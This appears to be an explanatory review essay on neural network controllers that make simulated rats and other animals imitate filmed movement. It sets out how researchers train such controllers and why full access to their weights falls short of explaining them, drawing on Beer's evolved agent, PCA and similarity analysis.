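# Neural network controllers trained to imitate animals: how fully they can be inspected, and what inspection reveals

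## How a network learns to move like an animal, and what "transparent" can mean

A virtual animal is a simulated animal body together with an artificial neural network that moves it. The body has the bones, joints and masses of a real species, and a physics simulator computes how gravity, friction and contact with the ground act on it. The network, called the neural controller, receives the state of the body many times a second and returns a command for each joint or muscle. In motion imitation, researchers film a real animal and train the controller by rewarding it when the simulated body moves like the real one. Researchers have trained such controllers for rats, fruit flies, worms, stick insects and the forelimb of a mouse.

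A controller of this kind does a job that an animal's nervous system does, but it runs on a computer, where researchers can read and change every number in it. Several researchers who build such controllers have therefore called them transparent. That word can mean quite different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the controllers are made.

### What a film of an animal leaves out

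Cameras and tracking software now record an animal's posture in great detail, but forces are much harder to measure. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, judge it prohibitively difficult to measure muscle activity or joint torques (turning forces) in a freely moving animal. Researchers also can't simply calculate the forces from video, because many combinations of muscle activity produce the same movement. Movement scientists call this Bernstein's degrees-of-freedom problem. For example, a person can hold an elbow at a right angle with relaxed muscles or with the muscles on both sides tensed, and the elbow looks the same on camera.

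The nervous system is even harder to study, and *The embodied brain*, a review by Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), lists the obstacles. Recording from muscles can disturb the behaviour under study, which limits how many muscles an experimenter can record from at once. In large animals such as primates, researchers using dense electrode arrays cannot yet identify the individual cells they record from. Establishing causes requires interventions, and most existing ones affect either a small number of neurons or a whole region or cell type. Researchers still mostly cannot make patterned changes across a large network.

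A simulated body with a working controller gets around these obstacles, though it is still only a simulation. Neuroscientists have long interpreted neurons by correlating their activity with features of movement, such as the speed of a limb. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, object that physics ties these features together, so the correlations are hard to tell apart, and that a list of correlations cannot move a body as a controller can. Ijspeert (2026), in *Neuromechanical models deepen our understanding of animal motor control*, similarly values such models because they test whether a proposed mechanism is sufficient to generate behaviour. Passing that test does not show that the animal uses the same mechanism.

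### From video to joint angles

The rat is the example to follow in detail. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat body and trained a network to solve four tasks with it. The skeleton matches the bone lengths and mass distribution of Long Evans rats, a laboratory strain. Specifying a pose takes three numbers for the body's position, four for its orientation and 67 for the joints. The researchers count these as 74 degrees of freedom, of which only 38 have an actuator, a simulated motor that applies torque.

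Five years later, Aldarondo and colleagues trained controllers to make this body imitate real rats, using a procedure they named MIMIC, for motor imitation and control. They first filmed seven rats, one at a time, roaming a round arena one metre across, using six synchronised cameras at 50 frames a second. They hung pieces of breakfast cereal on strings to encourage the rats to rear up. The recordings total 607 hours, and electrodes in the rats' brains recorded neural activity at the same time.

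A tracking network called DANNCE, which the team had prepared by labelling about 970 frames by hand, then located 23 landmarks on the rat in three dimensions in every frame. The simulator needs joint angles, but the landmarks lie on the surface of the animal and the joints lie inside. An algorithm called STAC (simultaneous tracking and calibration) estimates the angles by alternating between two fits. It holds the distances between the landmarks and the skeleton fixed and finds the pose that best reproduces the landmarks, then holds the poses fixed and corrects the distances. Three rounds of these fits were enough. This step, called inverse kinematics, recovers joint angles from visible positions and still involves no forces.

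The team picked 842 five-second clips from the result as training material, about seventy minutes of rat behaviour in total. They favoured clips in which the rat was moving, because otherwise the controllers tended to learn to keep the body still.

### Finding the forces by trial and error

The remaining step is to find torques that move the simulated skeleton through the recorded poses. A function that does this is called an inverse dynamics model. It takes a body's present state and a desired state, and computes the forces that lead from one to the other. A forward model instead computes the next state from the present state and the forces. MIMIC obtains the inverse model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to favour those that earned more reward.

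Each step of the loop covers a fiftieth of a second of simulated time. The controller receives the state of the simulated body, which includes joint angles and velocities and readings from simulated sensors of acceleration, rotation, force and touch. It also receives the reference trajectory, usually the next five frames of the recording (a tenth of a second), expressed relative to where the simulated body is now. The controller returns 38 torques, and the simulator (MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine) applies them and computes the new state. In a variant, the network gives target positions for the joints and a further calculation determines the forces.

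After each step the program scores the match with the recording. Four reward terms compare the simulated rat with the real one: the horizontal position of the centre of mass, the velocities of the joints, the positions of the extremities and the orientation of the body. Each has the same form. For the centre of mass it is

r = exp(−100 · d²),

where d is the distance between the simulated and the recorded position. With d in metres, an error of one centimetre gives a reward of 0.99 and an error of ten centimetres gives 0.37, so the reward hardly registers small slips and falls off quickly after that. A fifth term subtracts a little for the use of force. If the body strays too far from the recording, the program ends the attempt and starts another. Some 4,000 copies of the simulation ran in parallel, and a typical controller took two to three days to train.

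The controller never receives forces measured in a rat, and no such measurements exist for these recordings. The reward depends on the movement and, weakly, on using little effort, so any pattern of torques that produces the right movement with little enough effort can earn a high reward.

The controller has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder passes the reference trajectory and the state of the body through two layers of 1,024 units each and compresses them into a latent vector, a list of 60 numbers that summarises the upcoming movement. The decoder combines the latent vector with the current state of the body and produces the torques. The team tried several decoders, and those with recurrent layers, which carry activity over from one step to the next, imitated best.

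The latent vector is noisy by design. For each of the 60 numbers the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and during training the program draws the actual value at random from the corresponding bell curve. A penalty then pulls every curve towards a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and for a single latent number it comes to

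½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

This penalty is zero only when μ is 0 and σ is 1, whatever the rat is about to do. The latent number is then pure noise and carries no information about the coming movement. Any departure from these values increases the penalty, so training keeps a distinction between movements only where it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Aldarondo and colleagues added this compression to help the controller cope with movements outside its training set. A stronger penalty made imitation slightly worse.

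The trained controllers followed clips that were not in the training data well enough that the team could run them over all 607 hours. Most of the error that built up was drift, in which the pose stayed correct but the body gradually moved away from the real rat's position.

The controller produces only the forces needed to follow a plan, which the recording supplies a tenth of a second at a time. It does not choose between behaviours such as grooming and walking, so the team consider their models suited to the short timescales of motor control but not to the long-term organisation of behaviour.

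### MIMIC-MJX and SCAMPER

MIMIC was hard for others to use because its makers had not fully released the software and it needed a large computing cluster. MIMIC-MJX, an open-source successor from an overlapping team, runs the simulation and the training together on a single graphics processor. The rat controller came close to its final performance after about 650 million steps, or about 75 days of simulated time at 100 steps a second. A few minutes of filmed behaviour was enough training data for it to imitate clips it had not seen.

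On such unseen clips, Zhang and colleagues report a median error of about 5 mm between the filmed landmarks and the fitted skeleton, and about 7 mm between the fitted skeleton and the simulated rat. Both are below 5% of an adult rat's body length, but they can add up because the simulated rat is compared only with the fitted skeleton. In longer trials, about 83% of runs were still following the recording after two minutes, although the training clips had lasted five seconds.

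The framework also works for other bodies. Zhang and colleagues used very different settings for different animals, and their settings for the rat differ from those used in 2024.

| Body | Recorded behaviour | Actuators | Size of latent vector | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Walking, rearing, grooming | 38 torque motors | 16 | 100 |
| Fruit fly | Walking | 61 torque motors | 60 | 500 |
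| Mouse arm | Reaching | 9 muscles | 4 | 400 |
| Stick insect | Walking | 41 torque motors | 60 | 100 |
| Worm | Crawling | 95 muscles | 8 | 10 |

Zhang and colleagues call the latent vector the "motor intention" because it encodes the poses the body should reach next. The name is an interpretation of a vector built by compressing the differences between the current pose and the next five target poses. Whether anything in an animal should be called by the same name is a separate question.

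They also froze the decoder's weights and trained a new network to feed it latent vectors, rewarding the new network only for keeping the virtual rat at a given speed. The result walked much like a rat, but never faster than about 0.6 metres a second, near the upper end of the speeds in the recordings. A network trained from scratch reached two metres a second, with a jittery gait unlike a rat's. Imitation teaches a network how to move, which a reward for reaching a goal leaves unspecified.

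In October 2026, *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* introduced SCAMPER, a system whose virtual rat can also move without a recording to follow. In the first of four training stages, a network learns to imitate the recordings, much as before. In the second, an encoder and a decoder learn to reproduce that network's torques, while another network, the motion prior, learns to predict the latent vector from the state of the body alone. Because the encoder and the motion prior adapt to each other during training, the predictions are conservative and mostly continue whatever the body is doing. In the third stage, the encoder is frozen and a new network, the behaviour prior, learns to match it. This network comes much closer to the encoder than the motion prior does (a divergence of 5.88 nats, a unit of information, against 14.35) and also captures transitions between behaviours.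 Latent vectors drawn at random from the behaviour prior make the virtual rat wander and rear by itself.

A fourth stage trains a network to perform tasks by adding corrections to the motion prior and switching to the behaviour prior when the rat needs to explore. The virtual rat then trotted and galloped much as real rats do, although the recordings contained neither gait. In a foraging test with treats far from the starting point, only the full system succeeded, out of four tested.

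SCAMPER learned from a single hour of behaviour. It drives torque motors instead of muscles, and its rat cannot see or hear. When it generates movement without a recording, there is no real rat's movement to compare frame by frame, so the tests of realism compare overall statistics, such as how much time the body spends at each height. A controller can therefore pass these tests without reproducing any specific movement of a real animal.

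### Access, explanation and correspondence

Aldarondo and colleagues describe the rat's controller as "fully configurable and transparent". A 2024 article about the same work in the Harvard Gazette, the university's news outlet, calls virtual animals "convenient and fully transparent models for studying neural circuits". Zhang and colleagues describe a system whose neural and physical variables are "fully observable and manipulable". These strong claims conflate three different things.

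Full access means being able to read, replay and change every weight, activation and input of a controller. Neural network controllers allow this almost by definition, and it is very useful in practice. When Aldarondo and colleagues ran their controllers over the rat recordings, they stored the latent means and deviations, the states of the recurrent layers, and the torques and forces at every joint, frame by frame. They could also switch off or reshape the noise and run the same stretch of behaviour again. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can silence chosen units, or retrain an identical network under altered conditions. No experimenter can do this with a rat. Outside the laboratory, access also depends on what is published. MIMIC-MJX does better here than its predecessor because its code, data and trained networks are all public.

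To explain the controller, we also need an account that is shorter than the network itself and predicts what the controller does, including after someone changes its parts. Calling it "an inverse dynamics model" describes the job the team trained the network to do, and the phrase would fit any controller that does that job, however it works inside. It doesn't identify which units matter for rearing or predict what would happen without them. Aldarondo and colleagues seem to recognise this gap. Their paper calls the network transparent but also proposes brain-inspired architectures for future versions, partly to improve "interpretability", which suggests that full access to the network had not already provided it.

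Correspondence with the animal is the further claim that the animal's nervous system works as the explanation of the controller says. Some evidence supports this claim, since activity in the rat controller predicted neural activity in two motor regions of real rats better than any measured feature of their movement did. But the way the controllers are made also gives reason for caution. The model rat has motors instead of muscles. Any adequate set of torques earns the reward, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their controllers "do not necessarily reflect the animal's actual motor commands". Their abstract has also become more cautious. The December 2025 version of *MIMIC-MJX* offered "biologically-plausible" control policies, while the current text calls them "biomechanically grounded", which is a claim only about the body.

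Wang-Chen and Ramdya, who are enthusiastic about the method, make a similar distinction. They call the simulated body and its controller a "fully accessible" system, but add "at least in principle". They also warn that the ease of producing plausible results in simulation can create a "false sense of confidence" about quantities nobody has measured in the animal.

The three claims need different evidence. A released set of weights and a working simulator establish full access. An explanation of the controller has to hold up in experiments on the controller, and a claim that the controller corresponds to real animals has to hold up in experiments on animals. A study can establish one of these claims without establishing the others, so each result about a virtual animal has to be judged against each claim separately.

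## Why reading every number is not yet an explanation

With full access to a virtual animal, researchers can run experiments on it as well as read its numbers. They can add weight to the tail or make the floor slippery, keep the software and the random numbers the same, and compare the result with the original run. Wang-Chen and Ramdya value such "what if" trials as a way to probe causes. Researchers also know exactly what the training rewarded, which they can't look up for a rat.

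These are large advantages, and they make explanations much easier to test. Someone still has to find the explanation.

### How much there is to read

Take a single network layer of a common recurrent type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), with 512 units and 512 inputs. Each unit holds a memory, its cell value, and has four sets of weights. One set computes new content for the memory, and the other three control how much the unit stores, keeps and passes on. Each set needs 512 weights for the inputs, 512 for the layer's own previous output and one constant, so the layer has

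4 × 512 × (512 + 512 + 1) = 2,099,200 parameters.

At 50 steps a second, one hour of behaviour yields 50 × 3,600 × 512 = 92,160,000 cell values. The 607 hours of rat recordings would yield about 56 billion, all from one layer. A sparsely wired network can produce even more values per hour. The network in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026), which drives a simulated humanoid robot, has only 101,263 nonzero recurrent weights, but its 3,609 recurrent states update 50 times a second, so an hour of walking would produce about 650 million values.

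Someone working through the LSTM layer by hand, at one multiplication a second and without sleep, would need 24 days to cover a fiftieth of a second of movement. The philosopher Creel (2020) argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even a person who traced every step of a complex program might not understand how the steps interact to produce the result, or how much each contributed.

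Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and data. Each can exist without the others. A virtual animal offers a great deal of run transparency, and the code that defines its network is short and readable. But people wrote only the learning procedure. Training produced the procedure that the weights carry out, so researchers still have to discover it, even with full access to the network and a record of every neuron's response.

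Researchers who study language models are in the same position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate these models comprehensively but still have little consensus on a framework for explaining them.

### What a shorter account has to do

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require two things of a mechanistic explanation: an algorithm simpler than the network, and a map showing where in the network the algorithm runs. Write N for a step of the network's computation, A for the matching step of the algorithm, and τ for the map, which translates a pattern of activity h into a state of the algorithm. The explanation is consistent if

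τ(N(h)) = A(τ(h)).

In words, running the network and then translating gives the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm.

An account could satisfy this equation in ordinary operation by tracking something that only correlates with the real cause, so the equation must also hold when someone intervenes on the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a formal version of this requirement, in which the interventions on the algorithm must be exactly the translations of interventions on the network.

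A researcher might propose that a certain group of units in a rat controller encodes whether the animal is rearing, and that the controller stiffens the hind legs whenever it is. To test this, the researcher would copy the activity of those units from a moment of rearing into a moment of walking. If the proposal is right, the hind legs should stiffen. The researcher would repeat such swaps many times and score the proposal by the share of swaps after which the network and the proposed algorithm agree.

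A controller's torques vary continuously, so no short account will "agree" with the network exactly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the standard definition for counting an account as either an abstraction of the network or not, when real explanations vary in quality and completeness. A sensible standard for virtual animals would therefore state how large an error it tolerates, and over which movements and interventions. It would also state how long the account may be, since the full network matches itself perfectly but is useless as an explanation.

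### Whether a short account exists

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) worry in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that there may be no short account of how a trained network works. They point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Researchers then have a complete description of it but cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

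Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compressibility. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go. Each rule added to a Go manual helps a little, but much is always left out. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects resembles Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. No principle implies this, so a network has to store it. Engineers have compressed image-recognition networks, but not readily below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions are no easier for a person to read.

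The argument applies less clearly to virtual animals. The rat controllers learned from about seventy minutes of movement by a single body that obeys known laws of physics. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models where the world is simple, and their example comes from motor control. It is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which moves the eyes to compensate for head movements. A rat's walking, rearing and grooming are far more complicated than that reflex, but they may well be more compressible than the contents of the internet. The 60-number latent vector offers little evidence either way, because the decoder that turns it into torques is no smaller.

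Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the learning rule, the architecture and the objective instead of the trained weights. All three are available for a virtual animal, and they explain a good deal, such as why the controller tracks the recording and why it limits the force it uses. But networks that share all three can still work differently inside, so knowing them isn't enough to identify a given controller's mechanism. Comparing that mechanism with an animal's requires examining the trained network.

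Lillicrap and Kording say that success would mean having an intermediate language for describing trained networks that is good enough for people to write a program that constructs a working network without any training. No explanation of a motion-imitation controller discussed so far comes near that standard. They allow that such explanations may one day exist, and would be much easier to find for an artificial network than for a brain.

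### One network, many explanations

Even if a short account exists, thousands of others may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The researchers first listed the network's circuits, meaning subsets of its units and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each circuit as a sequence of logical operations such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where swaps of the kind described above gave perfect agreement. They found 159 such places, including some for each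 algorithm.

Part of this abundance is harmless redundancy, since a network with spare units can easily contain many sub-networks that would each suffice. It is more serious that two different algorithms both got perfect scores on the intervention test. The researchers already had full access to the network, and it did not help them choose between the two.

An XOR network is much simpler than a virtual rat's controller. Apart from the noise added in training, XOR has only four possible input pairs, so few cases could expose a wrong explanation. A controller has to produce 38 torques across thousands of different postures. Having to do more seems to reduce the number of possible explanations, which fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, up to about four functions. Increasing the network's size had the opposite effect. As the hidden layers grew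 from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. It is unknown which effect is stronger in a controller.

Evidence from larger models suggests that whether a behaviour has more than one explanation depends on the situation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests on language models from three families, covering every subset of the group of neurons that an analysis would normally present as the explanation. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If controllers behave similarly, it might be easier to identify a single explanation for a well-practised gait than for a movement at the edge of the training data, but that is a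 guess.

### When a partial account is enough

Many researchers would reply that we don't need a single true explanation. Méloux and colleagues themselves describe this pragmatic position, in which an account is good if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motions.

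Creel defends partial transparency with practical examples. A program called LIME can explain a medical classifier's decision about one patient by fitting a simple formula to the classifier's behaviour on similar cases. The explanation might be that sneezing and headache without fatigue pointed to flu. The classifier never uses that formula, but a doctor can check whether the reasons make sense. Google researchers generated pictures of what an image-recognition network recognised as a dumbbell, and the pictures included arms, probably because the training photographs mostly showed dumbbells in people's hands. The researchers learned something true and useful about the network even though most of its workings remained obscure.

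Lillicrap and Kording grant that a simplified model of how the brain computes eye movements could be useful for prediction, but they doubt that a compact model could capture the whole computation in a complicated domain.

The pragmatic reply works well for someone who wants to repair or improve a controller, but less well for someone who wants to learn about animals. If two incompatible accounts predict the controller equally well, an engineer can use either, but a neuroscientist looking for the controller's mechanism in a rat has to know which one to look for. Researchers could still test both accounts in rats, but they would then be using animal experiments to settle a question that full access to the model had left open.

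### The body belongs to the mechanism

So far the network has been treated as the thing to explain. For a controller that is too narrow, because what it receives depends on what it has just done. Write h for the internal state of a recurrent controller, s for the state of the body and its surroundings, and o for what the sensors report about s. Each step then looks like this:

- the controller issues a command, a = π(h, o)
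- it updates its own state, h′ = f(h, o)
- the body and the world respond, s′ = G(s, a)

The new state s′ determines the next sensor readings, and the loop starts again. The weights determine π and f but not G, which depends on the masses of the limbs, the friction of the floor and everything else in the simulator.

Reading only the weights reveals how the controller would respond to any input, including combinations of joint angles and forces that never occur, but not which inputs do occur. It also doesn't reveal what a command achieves, because the same knee torque moves the foot when the foot is in the air and pushes the body when the foot is on the ground. A unit whose activity rises and falls with every stride might be producing the rhythm or following the swing of the legs.

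Some of the information processing may even happen outside the network, in the body. In a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Brunton, who builds joint models of nervous systems and bodies, argues that good use of a body's mechanics greatly simplifies what the nervous system has to do. In *Backpropagation through Soft Body* (2025), Tomioka, Inoue and colleagues optimised simulated controllers and soft bodies together and found that the two shared the information processing. They could also move functions of an optimised controller into the body by using its physical dynamics to compute. Inspecting the controller's weights after such a transfer would not reveal the function that had been moved.

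Motion imitation usually trains only the controller and leaves the body fixed, so it may divide the work between them differently. A simulated body is as open to inspection as the network, because its equations are in the simulator. The controller and body form a closed loop, so an explanation has to cover both, but the loop doesn't reduce access to either.

### Beer's agent

An explanation of a whole loop is possible if the loop is small enough. The best-known example comes from Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. The agent is a disc that slides left and right while objects fall towards it from above. It has to position itself under circles and get out of the way of diamonds. Its eye consists of seven rays, each connected to a sensory neuron whose input grows as an object on that ray comes closer. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons,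 which also connect to one another, and these drive two motor neurons. That makes 14 neurons and 70 connections. Each neuron follows, in slightly simplified form, the equation

Tᵢ · dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ,

where s is the neuron's state, T sets how slowly it changes, w is the strength of a connection, θ shifts a neuron's threshold, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and I is input from the eye. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the parameters and keeps the better versions, found the values. Over 10,000 random trials the best agent scored 97.08%.

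Beer first studied the agent's behaviour. The agent centres an object in its view, then moves back and forth beneath it before settling under a circle or veering away from a diamond. Tests with altered shapes showed that it responds mainly to width. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42. The agent switches from catching to avoiding at about 33, though it also catches some objects about 40 wide.

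Beer next treated the agent and object as a single system with 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. He plotted three of them, the two positions and the output of one interneuron. In this plot, the paths of the test trials form two bundles that wind around each other as the agent scans. For a circle, the bundles cross three times and then collide on the midline, where the agent stops and makes the catch. Wider objects unwind the bundles, which then miss this collision, and the agent escapes. At a width of about 40, the bundles have unwound far enough to collide at the third crossing, which explains the odd catches. If this is right, still wider objects should produce collisions at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tested wider diamonds, and catches reappeared in two further ranges of width, from about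 48 to 54 and from about 59 upwards.

To find out why the bundles have this shape, Beer held an object still at each point in the agent's view and calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually settle. The resulting map has regions that draw the agent towards the object, regions that drive it away, and a central zone where it comes to rest. The neurons take time to respond, so a moving agent keeps overshooting the midline, which produces the scanning. Circles end up in the central zone. With diamonds, the regions that drive the agent away are larger and push it out before it can come to rest.

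Finally, Beer traced the map to the neurons. During the last scan of a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active and suppresses interneuron 9, which had been driving the movement. As expected, cutting the connection between them at that moment made the agent slide past the circle and avoid it.

This account meets the standard set out earlier very well. It is shorter than a list of the agent's possible trajectories, covers the body and the world as well as the network, and correctly predicted both new behaviour and the effect of an intervention. Beer found no neuron or group of neurons that represents circles, or even width, and no moment at which the agent decides, which will surprise anyone who expects to find familiar concepts inside a network. Swapping the object for the other shape partway through a trial showed that the agent's commitment came and went until very late in the fall.

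Even so, the explanation is incomplete. Beer set interneuron 10 aside as unimportant, although removing it lowered performance on circles from 95.08% to 88.77%. Beer also concedes that nobody can fully visualise or characterise the 16-dimensional dynamics of even this agent. The analysis works because the agent's behaviour occupies only a tiny part of that space.

### What stops the method from scaling

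The LSTM layer described above has about 30,000 times as many weights as Beer's agent has connections, and it also has far more combinations of variables to search. Beer found an informative view by trying out such combinations. There are 560 ways to choose three variables from 16, and more than 22 million ways to choose three units from 512, before counting any variables of the body. The map of resting speeds needed only two coordinates, the object's horizontal and vertical position. A pose of the virtual rat takes 74 numbers, so a grid with ten values for each would have 10⁷⁴ points. Beer's agent also has only five interneurons, few enough for a person to follow on a diagram which neurons inhibit which.

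Computers can search for informative views, and real behaviour again occupies only a small part of the space. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this approach with larger networks that navigate mazes and play simple video games. Like Beer, they analyse the network and its environment as one system. Once a network had adapted to a task, its internal state settled into a closed loop and returned to it after a disturbance. To test for this convergence, they started two runs a tiny distance apart and averaged the logarithm of δₜ₊₁/δₜ over many steps, where δₜ is the distance between the runs at step t. The average was generally negative for trained networks, meaning that the runs converged, and positive for untrained ones. Similar behaviours also produced loops of similar shape.

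This finding covers the whole closed loop and holds for several network designs and training methods, but it explains much less than Beer's analysis does. It shows that the behaviour is stable, but not which connections make the network turn left at a junction. The tasks also restart repeatedly, which Li and colleagues say helps to create the loops. Walking is repetitive too, but stopping to groom and then rearing is not, so the result may not apply to everything a virtual rat does.

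The philosopher Andy Clark raises a different doubt in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's work. He admires the analysis but questions whether it suits agents with several specialised subsystems. A person can press the wrong button while knowing that it is wrong, which suggests that judgement and control of movement are partly separate. Treating every variable alike, as Beer does, could hide such divisions. The objection has limited force against present motion-imitation controllers, which follow a plan without judging it, but more force against extending an explanation of such a controller to a rat, whose brain both follows plans and judges them.

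Beer didn't expect the method to scale directly. Agents like this one are meant to clarify concepts, as frictionless planes did for physics, and Beer warns that "detailed, realistic models are often as difficult to understand as the original system". Virtual animals are models of this kind. Researchers can compare them with living animals because they are realistic, but that realism also makes them too complex for the one method that has come close to explaining a complete agent.

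## What recorded activity shows about a controller

Beer's agent had few enough neurons for one person to follow. For larger controllers, most researchers use the methods neuroscientists apply to brains. They record the units' activity while the body moves, then search the recording for patterns that correlate with the movement. These methods should work at their best on such controllers, because every unit is recorded.

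*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* describes a test of several such methods on one family of controllers. The researchers asked whether a neuroscientist could understand a virtual rodent.

### A rodent trained on tasks

The rodent has the same body that later imitated real rats, but its controller never received a recording of an animal. Training rewarded it only for success at four tasks:

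- running along a corridor at a set speed and jumping over gaps
- collecting blue orbs in a maze
- climbing out of a hilly, bowl-shaped region
- touching an orb with a forepaw and touching it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100

Nothing told the network which task it faced, so it had to work that out from a camera on the rodent's head.

The trained rodent ran, jumped, reared, climbed and spun. It galloped at four to five strides a second, as rats do, but the researchers acknowledge that its movements did not exactly match those of real rats. Training on task rewards alone often produces such differences. When Zhang and colleagues gave the bowl task to a network without imitation training, it failed to escape with torque motors. It escaped with motors that move joints to target positions, but still moved unnaturally. Findings about the task-trained rodent therefore describe one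 way of controlling a rat's body, which may differ from how real rats do it.

The controller has two modules built from LSTM layers. The core receives the camera image and the body's sensory signals. The policy, which has one to three layers, receives the core's output and the sensory signals, and issues the motor commands. Training adjusts the core only to predict future reward, never to correct errors in the motor commands. The researchers recorded 25 trials of each task for every version of the network.

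### The main directions of activity

At any moment the activity of a layer with 128 units is a list of 128 numbers, or a point in a space with 128 dimensions. As the body moves, the point traces a path. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight line along which the points of this path spread out most. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In matrix terms, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

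C = (1/T) Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ − x̄)ᵀ,

where xₜ is the activity at time t, x̄ its average and T the number of time points. Each eigenvalue, divided by the sum of them all, gives the share of the variance that its component explains. If two units always rise and fall together, a single component describes both.

*Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) explains why neuroscientists expect a few components to be enough to describe neural activity. The connections between neurons limit which patterns of activity can occur, so the activity may stay on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. When monkeys reached for targets, three dimensions of activity in the brain's motor areas were enough to tell the targets apart.

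PCA of the virtual rodent's behaviour showed that joint speeds and forces covered much the same range in all four tasks, while slower patterns, lasting up to a few seconds, differed more between tasks. The rodent apparently reused short movements in different longer sequences. The network's activity also divided by timescale, with core units typically fluctuating over one to ten seconds and policy units within a second.

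### Comparing tables of similarity

The researchers used representational similarity analysis to find out what each layer encoded. This method compares two systems by whether they represent the same pairs of situations as similar. Behaviour doesn't divide naturally into separate situations, so the researchers first sorted the time points into 50 clusters of similar behaviour. They then averaged each layer's activity within each cluster to get a matrix X, with one row per cluster and one column per unit. A second matrix, Y, contains measurements such as joint speeds or forces for the same clusters.

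After centring every column on zero, one computes two tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K measures how alike two clusters are in the network's activity, and the matching entry of L measures how alike they are in the behaviour. The centred kernel alignment index (CKA) compares the tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

The similarity score is 1 when the tables are identical apart from scale, and 0 when they have nothing in common. Rotating the whole pattern of activity leaves K unchanged, so which units carry the information doesn't matter.

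By this measure, the policy layers matched fast movements better than the core did. The core's match was more moderate, and it was stronger for slow movements than for fast ones. In networks with three policy layers, the first was closest to slow features and the last to fast ones. When the same behaviour, such as running, occurred in two tasks, the policy tended to encode it similarly in both, while the core's encoding varied more. The researchers concluded that the core turns sensory input into a signal about the task, and that this signal steers a policy that reuses movements.

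Training determined part of this in advance, because it made the core predict reward and the policy produce movement. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the agreement between their findings and the training as a check on their methods. The reuse of movements across tasks and the ordering of the policy layers from slow to fast are more informative, because nobody built them in.

Even the last policy layer matched the forces only weakly, and the researchers inferred that the networks mainly reflect behaviours rather than forces. The weak match is puzzling because this layer produces the motor commands, so it must contain the information that determines the forces.

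Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) show in *Representation biases* that a network can compute something that barely appears in its leading principal components. They trained a small network to classify its inputs in two independent ways, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). The network did both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, where both answers play the same role, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy answer and almost no trace of the hard one.

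Similarity analysis was misleading in the same way. A network trained on both problems looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard problem didn't look especially similar to one another. This is partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more of the variance. Nonlinear features can also take several forms that no linear transformation converts into one another. A low CKA score for forces may therefore mean only that forces account for little of the layer's variance.

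### Sequences and rotations

Similarity tables don't show the order of events. During the double tap, the rodent's units peaked one after another, together covering the whole interval between the touches. A diagram of this sequence can mislead, because sorting units by peak time produces a neat diagonal even from random noise. The evidence from running is better, because the researchers sorted the units of the last policy layer by their peaks in one task, applied the same order to the other tasks, and found that the sequence largely held.

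They then looked for rotations with a method called jPCA. It starts from the leading principal components, six in this case, and fits the equation

dx/dt = Mx, with Mᵀ = −M,

where x is the state of the network along those components. A matrix M with this property can produce only rotation. In two dimensions the equation becomes dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁, which describes a point going round a circle ω/2π times a second. Six components yield three such planes, each with its own frequency.

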